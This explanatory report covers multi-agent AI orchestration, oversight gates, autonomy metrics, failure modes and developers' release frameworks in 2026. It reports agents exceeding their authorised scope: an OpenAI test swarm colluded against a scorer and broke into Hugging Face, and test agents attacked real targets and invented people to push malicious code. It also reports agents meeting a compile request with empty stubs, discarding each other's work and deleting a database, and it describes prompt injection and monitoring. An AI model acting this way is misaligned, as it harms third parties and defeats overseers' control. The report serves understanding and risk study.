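# How highly autonomous AI systems come into use in business, government, intelligence and the military

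## What does it mean for one AI system to direct others, and how does such a system come into use?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with software tools. It is built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The tools may be a web browser, a command line, a customer database or a payment system. They let an agent issue a refund, for example, instead of just explaining how to get one, as a chatbot would. Developers increasingly build systems in which one agent starts and directs others, partly because a single model loses track of very long jobs and partly because different parts of a job need different tools. Software companies already use such systems. Banks, government departments, intelligence services and armed forces are at earlier stages, which vary widely, and they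 often use models from the same few companies.

An *orchestrator* is an agent that splits a goal into tasks, gives them to other agents and combines their results. A *subagent* gets its task and permissions from an orchestrator and receives no instructions directly from a person. A *delegation chain* is the line of instructions that runs from a person through one or more agents to an action. An agent's *authorised scope* is the actions that the responsible people have allowed it to take and the data and systems they have allowed it to use. Software may or may not enforce these limits.

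### One task, from instruction to result

*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes any agent by four parts, Φ = (I, C, T, M). I is the instruction, including the objective and the test of success; C is the context, or background information; T is the set of tools; and M is the underlying model. The orchestrator can take only two actions. Delegate(Φ) creates a subagent with those parts, and Finish(y) ends the job with the answer y. The orchestrator cannot open a file or run a command itself, though in other designs it can. The subagent works only from I and C and can use only the tools in T.

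*The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) illustrates the sequence with a loan application. All three work for Skan AI, a vendor in this market, and their example is a design, with no results reported. The orchestrator receives the goal of assessing an applicant, splits it into data extraction, risk assessment, compliance review and fraud screening, and works out which tasks must wait for others. It then assigns each task to a subagent with the information and tools it needs, under rules the bank has fixed in advance, such as lending law and its own risk limits. The subagents work in parallel where they can, while the system records progress so that a failed step can restart from a saved point. The outputs are then checked against a required format and the bank's rules, and any work that fails is rerun. Finally, the orchestrator merges the results.

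Control depends partly on the tools in T, which determine whether a subagent is technically limited to its authorised scope. If the bank has allowed the extraction agent only to read documents, but T includes a general command line, the agent can do far more than anyone authorised. Control also depends on what the subagent reports to the orchestrator. In the design of Ruan and colleagues, a subagent typically returns a short summary, the relevant files and, after a failure, error messages. If an action appears in none of these, neither the orchestrator nor the person overseeing it will see that action.

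Splitting the work does not always improve results. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the model, Ruan and colleagues' orchestrated system solved an average of 71.6% of the tasks in three benchmarks at the first attempt, against 49.5% for the best rival framework. With the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, the averages were closer, at 58.4% and 54.8%, and a simpler framework did better on software repair, solving 84% of the tasks against 76% for the orchestrated system.

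### Twenty-six agents and one instruction

Subagents can start subagents of their own, so the number of agents can grow quickly. Suppose an orchestrator starts 5 subagents and each of these starts 4 more. That makes 1 + 5 + (5 × 4) = 26 agents. If each takes 10 actions, one human instruction leads to 260 actions. The agents in the lowest layer work from an instruction that other agents have reworded twice. If each agent in that layer started 4 more, the total would be 106 agents and 1,060 actions.

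An *approval gate* is a point at which an agent must stop until a person or a fixed rule allows the next action. The counts below follow from the 26-agent example, but the minutes and the share of risky actions are assumptions made for the calculation.

| Where the gate sits | Human decisions | Human time | What passes without a look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 260 | 130 minutes, at 30 seconds each | In principle nothing |
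| Before each new subagent starts | 25 | 50 minutes, at 2 minutes each | The actions themselves |
| Before actions that a rule marks as risky, say 1 in 20 | 13 | 26 minutes, at 2 minutes each | Whatever the rule misses |
| After the plan, before any work | 1 | 10 minutes | Every departure from the plan |
| Before the merged result takes effect | 1 | 30 minutes | Side effects along the way |

Requiring a person to approve every action is probably a poor trade-off, though it looks like the safest option. Agents that could work in parallel have to wait for one person, and someone who has clicked "allow" two hundred times is unlikely to read the next request closely. Reviewing the work only at the end takes little of that person's time, but it protects only where the work can still be undone at that point. A programmer can throw away a bad draft of code, but a payment or an email is much harder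 to take back.

Human attention is already scarce at Anthropic, which develops Claude. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, which draws on the same study, reports that agents are idle for about 80% of session time, waiting for human input. Adding gates, where agents must wait for a person, therefore takes up staff time and leaves machines idle, so a company has a standing reason to remove them.

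### Autonomy, authority and capability

An AI system's capability is what it can do, its authority is what it is allowed to do, and its autonomy is how long it acts without being prompted. A system can easily have a lot of one and little of another. An agent that sorts an archive all night with read-only access has a lot of autonomy and very little authority, while one that can transfer millions of dollars but stops for a signature before each transfer has a lot of authority and very little autonomy.

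Usage data suggest that people give AI models less autonomy than the models could handle. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median stretch of work without human intervention lasts about 45 seconds, according to company data reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The longest stretches (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across releases of new models, which *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* takes as a sign that better models were not the only cause and that existing models could already work alone for longer than they do.

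A human is *in the loop* if they must approve each action, *on the loop* if they watch and can intervene, and *out of the loop* if neither is true. These labels fit single actions better than whole systems, though people tend to apply them to whole systems. If a person must approve the plan but nobody watches what happens afterwards, a human is in the loop for the plan and out of it for all 260 actions. A *decision-support system* offers analysis or options and leaves the decision to a person, so it keeps a human in the loop, at least formally. US policy defines an *autonomous weapon system* as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

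Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the research group Epoch AI's finer scale for work, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy with no human in the loop. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, which is roughly "on the loop". Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and none at AL5.

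### What such systems can do in 2026

The best-known measure of capability comes from METR, a nonprofit funded mainly by private philanthropies, though the big AI companies give it free computing credits, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. METR determines how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks, gives the tasks to a model, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. That length is the model's *time horizon*. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours.

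The 16 hours reported for Mythos Preview is the time a person would need to do the work, and the model may take far less. Both Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* wrongly describe it as 16 hours of work by the model. The figure measures capability and doesn't indicate how long anyone should leave the system alone. It also requires the model to succeed only half the time, which is a low bar for unattended work.

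The measure has also reached its upper limit. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so its estimated horizon of 12 hours has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee raises the more basic objection that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, and much office work is none of these. Goals change partway through, other people have to agree, and colleagues may dispute whether the result is any good. A 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks therefore does not mean that a system can do 12 hours of a loan officer's or an intelligence analyst's work.

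The port of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, shows what a group of agents can do under the right conditions. Bun's developers wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he did this in 11 days in May with about 50 agent workflows. This is an insider's account, since Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought it. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once in four separate working copies of the code. For each piece, one agent wrote the new code, two others reviewed it assuming it was wrong, and a fourth applied the fixes. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the writer's reasoning.

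Sumner did much of the orchestrator's job himself. He spent three hours with Claude on a translation guide, tried the method on 3 files before applying it to all 1,448, chose the sequence of workflows and watched their output. When something went wrong, he had Claude change the workflow and left the agents to fix the faulty code.

Several things went wrong that bear on authorised scope. About two minutes into the full run, agents that shared a folder began issuing commands that set aside or discarded one another's unfinished work. No one had forbidden this, and the problem stopped once Sumner added a written instruction against such commands. Later, some of Bun's own stress tests threatened to use up the machine's resources. Sumner wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'", so he had the operating system cap memory and processor use, but the machine still crashed several times. On another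 occasion he asked for code that would compile, and the agents met the wording of the request but not its purpose by replacing the functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins.

Sumner himself made the final decision to merge the new version, which added just over a million lines, after the whole test suite had passed on every platform and he had made sure that the tests were really running. He puts the cost at about $165,000 at list prices and guesses that three engineers would have needed a year. Willison (2026) found signs of the Rust version in his own installed copy of Claude Code, which confirms that Anthropic shipped it but not that it is free of faults. Bun is close to a best case because it came with a test suite of more than a million checks that worked equally well on the old program and the new one, whereas a ministry that wants agents to draft policy has no comparable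 tests for their work.

Anthropic's own use is larger and more routine. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were at work at any moment on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. That month it blocked over 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system looks at the records afterwards and flags some 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Humans are on the loop in that they can step in, but software does nearly all the monitoring. The numbers are Anthropic's own, though the company says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such figures.

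By August, the agents that employees direct were also running for six hours for every hour of human work. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains that Anthropic assumed a 40-hour week for people and added up the running time of all agents and subagents, excluding only waits of more than 30 minutes. Ten subagents that run for an hour therefore count as ten hours, regardless of what they produce.

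### From the laboratory into use

A *deployment pathway* is the sequence of stages and approvals by which a system moves from development into use. It usually begins with *internal deployment*, in which the company that built a model uses it before, or without, releasing it to others. Internal models can be well ahead of public ones. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by the blogger thezvi, points out that OpenAI's published chart of its training progress shows a further gap between GPT-6.2 and its next internal model. Work done with internal models also reaches people outside the company. Sumner did much of the Bun port with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, and by 17 June the resulting code was running on customers' computers.

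Outside testing comes next or happens at the same time. Testers may try the model or examine the developer's *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. It had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, but asked for a bigger sample and finer answer options in the company's staff surveys. Outsiders see only what the developer lets them see, and may not be free to publish all of it. When METR later investigated how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which thezvi complained about in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) CSET, a research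 centre at Georgetown University, had warned in January in *When AI Builds AI* that public knowledge of this subject depends almost wholly on patchy, voluntary disclosure.

In a *staged release*, the developer first gives access to a few vetted users and widens it as evidence comes in. General access may follow, but the public version may refuse requests that the vetted users' version accepts. General access starts a second pathway for adopters such as banks and ministries, which must decide which tools to connect, how many subagents an orchestrator may start and where to put the gates. Most of an agent's authority comes from these choices.

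Governments may also get separate versions, with different safeguards or on separate computers. A classified network has no open connection to the internet, so the developer, or a cloud company on its behalf, has to install a copy of the model inside. Each update needs its own approval, and the copy can fall behind the public version. The developer's usual monitoring depends on seeing the traffic and may not reach that copy. If it doesn't, the agency that runs the network has to monitor the copy, as Anthropic's monitors do for its 30,000 agents.

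## Why are groups of agents harder to trust than single ones?

A company can test every agent in a group separately, find nothing wrong, and still have an unsafe group, because some failures arise only when one agent acts on what another has produced. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes many of these failures and the controls available for each. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote the report for the Australian government's industry department. Much of the report's evidence comes from experiments and simulations. The incidents of 2026 add evidence from live systems, though mostly from security tests rather than ordinary work.

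### Errors that accumulate and errors that copies share

Suppose a job takes 100 steps, each step goes right 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the whole job succeeds is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. For the 260 actions of the 26-agent example in the previous section, it is about 0.07. The chance is higher in real jobs, because some mistakes don't matter and later agents may correct others, though perhaps not many. Barrak, whose study Reid and colleagues cite, examined a chain in which one agent planned, a second carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier mistakes.

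Mistakes pass easily between agents that write to each other in ordinary prose. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot accurately passes the request to a booking agent. The request doesn't specify a departure airport or cabin class, so the booking agent relies on its usual assumptions, which fit an executive at head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. A form with required fields would have exposed the gaps before the purchase. Reid and colleagues call this a *structured handoff* and rate it among the most effective controls, although a form can't ensure that the airport entered is the right one.

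Another common remedy is to have a second agent review the first one's work. The table below shows the chance that the 100-step job succeeds if each reviewer catches nine in ten of the mistakes it can see and someone then fixes them. In the last column, half of all mistakes come from a blind spot that the worker and every reviewer share, as might happen if they were copies of one model.

| Reviewers per step | Independent errors | Half the errors shared |
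|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% |
| One | 90% | 58% |
| Two | 99% | 60% |
| Any number | Approaches 100% | At most 61% |

A second reviewer is well worth having when errors are independent, but when errors are shared it adds just under three percentage points, from 57.6% to 60.3%. Adding more copies never raises the figure above 61%.

The actual share of errors that agents have in common depends on the models and the task. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that when two of them were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. (This measures something different from the 50% assumed in the table.) Using a reviewer from a different company therefore helps less than one might hope. A check that isn't a language model can help more. In the port of Bun, the agents that wrote and reviewed the code were all copies of Claude, but there was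 no reason to expect the test suite to share their blind spots.

Agents also influence one another. Developers train language models to be agreeable, and agents in a discussion tend to move towards the apparent majority even when it is wrong. Having each agent answer before it sees the others' answers reduces this effect but doesn't remove the blind spots they share.

A group's files can also reinforce a false belief. In AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work in a shared digital environment, OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person contact list in 2025. When asked to look it up, a Claude model created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Using models from different companies didn't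 prevent the error.

### Permissions and instructions that travel

An agent that lacks permission for an action can ask an agent that has permission to do it. If the second agent treats the request as legitimate and complies, security engineers call it a *confused deputy*. If it carries out whatever the first agent asks, the first agent can effectively do anything that either one is permitted to do. In a group where every agent trusts every other in this way, each one effectively has the permissions of all. For example, a bank's document-reading agent with no access to payments could still cause one by asking an agent that has access.

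The usual defence is to narrow permissions at each step of the delegation chain, so that a subagent never has more than its orchestrator and preferably has only what its task needs. Reid and colleagues add that the agent holding the permission should check it again at the moment of action. In their example, a buyer mistakenly authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Similarly, when an orchestrator is stopped, its subagents may keep running unless the shutdown reaches them too or they have their own time limits.

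Hostile instructions can also spread through the links between agents. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and can mistake one for the other. An attacker may therefore get an agent to follow an instruction hidden in a web page or document, which is known as *prompt injection*. In a group, the agent may then pass the instruction on to others. Lee and Tiwari (2024) call the self-copying version *prompt infection*. On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, Riegler and Gautam counted 506 injection attempts in 72 hours, 60 of them duplicate posts from a single actor. The count doesn't measure how many agents obeyed.

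Filters catch some of these attacks. A stronger defense is to have an agent with no power to act read the untrusted text and pass on a paraphrase, so that an attack that fools this agent does little by itself. Narrow permissions also limit the damage if the attack gets further.

### Coordination that nobody asked for

Agents can also coordinate without an attacker or an instruction to do so. For example, sellers' pricing agents may each learn that rivals match every price cut and often follow a price rise, and so settle on high prices without exchanging messages. Assad and colleagues found that profit margins in German petrol markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not language models, but experimenters have reproduced similar behaviour with language models in simulated markets, which is weaker evidence about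 real ones.

The combined result can also be bad for the agents' own owners. In simulations by Piatti and colleagues, language models given neutral instructions usually exhausted a shared fishery or pasture quickly, although they could have used it sustainably. Each agent did its own task reasonably well, so testing any one of them alone would probably not have revealed the problem.

### Three tiers of control

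The Gradient Institute framework sorts systems into three tiers by how much common authority exists over the interacting agents. The risks of each tier carry over into the next.

| Tier | Who governs | Risk factors that become important | Main controls | Who can apply them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | Free-text handoffs, one model used throughout, delegation between agents, more output than people can review | Structured handoffs, narrowed permissions, a log of the whole chain, tests of the assembled system | The organisation |
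| Federated governance | Several organisations under agreed rules | Conflicting interests, different meanings for the same term, hidden logs, deals that one side cannot undo | Shared vocabulary, agent identities and logs, joint tests, cooling-off periods | The organisation, plus the platform or the parties to the agreement |
| Open environments | No common authority | Unknown counterparties, fake identities, shared tools that other agents may have altered | Narrow tasks, distrust of all incoming content, limits on exposure, signed tools | The organisation for its own agents; collective effort for the rest |

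A company that owns all the agents in a system can read every log, rerun the whole system in a test environment and switch everything off. When its agents deal with another company's, its logs cover only its own side. It can't inspect the other company's agents, so it has to guess at their design when it tests its own. It also needs the other company's cooperation to undo a purchase or a transfer of data. Shared rules can restore some of this control, for example by giving both companies a few hours to cancel a deal.

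Incentives weaken controls as well. A seller whose agents have drifted into high prices profits from them, so it has little reason to look for the problem. A company that limits its agents' use of a common resource loses out to companies that don't. Reid and colleagues therefore assign such controls to the platform or the agreement between the companies, but open environments have neither.

A company may also change tier without noticing. A customer-service agent built to serve people falls under singular governance until a customer sends their own agent, and the company is then dealing with software it doesn't control. Reid and colleagues recommend that a company in an open environment treat every counterparty as potentially hostile, even one that has cooperated so far.

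The framework is most useful for working out who could fix a given problem. It doesn't include probabilities for the failures or a recommended set of controls. There is also less evidence for the upper tiers. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies and startups in mid-2026 and found that systems designed to have agents work together were rare outside coding. They had not yet seen any organisation deliberately connect agents across several business functions. Agents that dealt with the public mostly had narrow tasks and strict limits.

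### The July break-in at Hugging Face

The largest incident of the year happened in the lowest tier, where control should be easiest. In July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a target program using one specified flaw. The agents all belonged to OpenAI, which intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained access to private data and parts of the company's internal systems.

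These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, and only secondarily to steal answers. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken through the specified flaw, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to fool the scorer. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they had also read the paper on the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. As far as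 the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

One agent came to act as an orchestrator, although OpenAI had not appointed one. During its active periods, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the message board, and 9 of 30 agents sampled at random had at some point received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had in certain cases included collaboration with other agents, which might explain why they accepted requests from agents they didn't know. If so, this was the confused deputy problem on a large scale, but the investigators had no mandate to test the explanation.

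Seven hundred out of tens of thousands of agents took part, which is a few percent at most. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined, although their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised it as outside their task. Contact with the group probably made a large difference, but many of the agents that found the board were already looking for a way to cheat, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

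OpenAI also had an earlier warning. Agents were leaving each other messages in June, and on 6 July the company replaced the software they had used to do it, which erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day the new agents were communicating too.

About 95% of the participants ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and has since deactivated. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its filters against cyberattacks switched off. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they mark. They had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. They found that it often adopted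 the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

### Tests by Anthropic and the UK government

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models (Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model) had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

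Two days before that disclosure, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a case in its own testing. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to break into a simulated network. The institute ran the test 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs (3%).

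These percentages are less reliable than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Most of the 19 actions were also part of a sustained effort by one agent to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI has found no resulting harm, but says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

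The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, so no agent had to break out of the test environment. OpenAI points out that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty instruction also made the task look impossible to complete within the permitted bounds. The faulty instruction can't be the whole explanation, because UK AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed for the intended solution.

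Tests of GPT-6 Astra, Sol's successor, gave conflicting results. On 28 September UK AISI reported a fully simulated test of a pre-release version, again with the cyber filters off. Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, against targets outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. In OpenAI's own test, however, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Socket, which sells security software, complains that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the less flattering independent findings, although the accompanying technical document included them.

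Both results could be correct. Completing an attack takes skill, so UK AISI's figure probably reflects Astra's greater ability as well as any greater tendency to stray. OpenAI measured whether the model crossed a boundary in different tasks. It also acknowledges that such evaluations can establish less when a model is aware that it is being tested. At the least, Astra's perfect score in one test is a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

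### From security tests to ordinary work

None of these incidents gives a failure rate for normal commercial use. The agents at OpenAI and UK AISI were told to break into something and ran without the usual filters, and many had tasks that were impossible or seemed so. An agent that processes insurance claims works under very different conditions. UK AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, but such activity could go unnoticed if nobody is looking for it. The institute found its own problem only because general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on the last day, three days after the problem began.

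In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. That suggests an improvement, but the ratio doesn't show how often either model misbehaves. Anthropic's internal monitor, described in the previous section, blocked about one action in 47,000 in August. At that rate, if each job took 260 actions, about one job in 180 would include a blocked action. But some blocks are presumably false alarms, and the count leaves out whatever the monitor missed.

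Public records don't fill the gap. Reid and colleagues note that incident databases mostly contain failures that became public, and companies have reputational reasons to keep the others quiet. The best-known cases from ordinary use are anecdotes that users posted on X, and they involve single agents. In one, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database. In another, a personal agent deleted the emails of Meta's alignment director. Nobody has published counts of both failures and successes for groups of agents in commercial use.

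## When do developers release, restrict or withhold a system?

The company that builds a model makes the first decision about who may use it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each adopted a frontier safety framework, which is a set of published rules for making that decision about their most capable models. The developer names dangerous capabilities in advance, sets a threshold for each and tests new models against those thresholds. A model that crosses a threshold must have certain safeguards, and the company then judges whether they are good enough to release the model.

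### Two frameworks

OpenAI rates a model's skill at cyberattacks as High or, above that, Critical under its Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal. The word "many" leaves OpenAI some room for judgement.

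The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. The research threshold is the most exact. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined yearly gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times, and at double speed it would be 9 × 9 = 81 times. Even this definition requires Anthropic to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help.

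### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic's framework originally committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0 of the framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

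Part of the reason was that it had turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had crossed the thresholds. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

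Anthropic also doubted that it could build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and had come to put competitiveness first. In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company named "heightened competition" as a reason for the change.

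In the policy, Anthropic justifies the change by pointing to a collective-action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument, since the danger to the public depends on every developer's models. But any developer can use it, and if they all do, nobody stops. Anthropic also acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, and it gave up the promise in advance because it thought the situation was likely.

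The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Further commitments apply only when Anthropic is confident that the other relevant developers are acting in the same way. The company also publishes safety goals, against which it grades itself, and a Risk Report every three to six months. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances. The company now discloses more than it did before, but outsiders can hold it to less.

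People disagree about how firm the old promise was. A critic in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying, more than a dozen times, that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to back out. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger whom earlier sections call thezvi, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider the commitment broken. Some of them concluded that no laboratory's voluntary safety commitments are worth much.

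### GPT-6 Astra goes through the gate

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, as defined in its framework, in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before and did not wait for proof. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent, including during training and testing.

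OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, it expects the staff on call to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour could therefore pass before anyone stops an agent. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, which makes it a substantial running cost.

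On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating. As evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data included some of the answers, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a single file.

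A Critical rating does not bar release, but OpenAI had to show that its safeguards covered both people who misuse the model and the model's own unauthorised actions. To limit misuse, it trained Astra to refuse more firmly. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If ten attempts were independent and each had an 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 59%. OpenAI therefore also uses separate filters to check traffic and sets tighter limits on accounts that look risky.

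The evidence on Astra's own conduct came largely from OpenAI's tests. In one, an automatic reviewer had just blocked an action, and Astra could look for a safer way or try to get round the block, which it never did. The results of UK AISI's simulated attacks, described in the previous section, were less reassuring. OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and no outside body had to agree.

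OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September to selected organisations. It kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers, and planned to extend them later to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else gets a model that refuses such work and has a monitor attached. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the monitor may stop legitimate jobs, including long agent tasks that have nothing to do with security. A person who uses ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may be able to review the flagged action and continue. When a company's own software calls the model directly, the task stops. A business that builds an orchestrator on Astra therefore has to plan for subagents that halt without warning.

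### The model that stayed inside

By contrast, OpenAI shelved a public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a 28 September Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal.

A staged release suits a model whose main danger is misuse, because the developer can choose who gets access. It helps much less with a model that oversteps its limits. A trusted bank employee can give such a model a proper instruction, and it can still take an action that nobody authorised. A capability threshold might not catch this problem either, since a new model may be no more skilled than the last one but less obedient.

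Anthropic handles the danger of misuse by selling one model with two levels of safeguards. In a June 2026 technical document covering both versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic states that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, filters block dangerous requests from most users, while vetted users can get exemptions. Like OpenAI's tester programme, this approach depends on choosing the right customers, and it offers little protection if the harm comes from the model's own behaviour.

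OpenAI also paused work on unreleased models several times during the year. Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards the results.

| Time in 2026 | What OpenAI paused | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| July, after the Hugging Face break-in | Frontier models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet | Work resumed piece by piece under new controls |
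| Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter rules |
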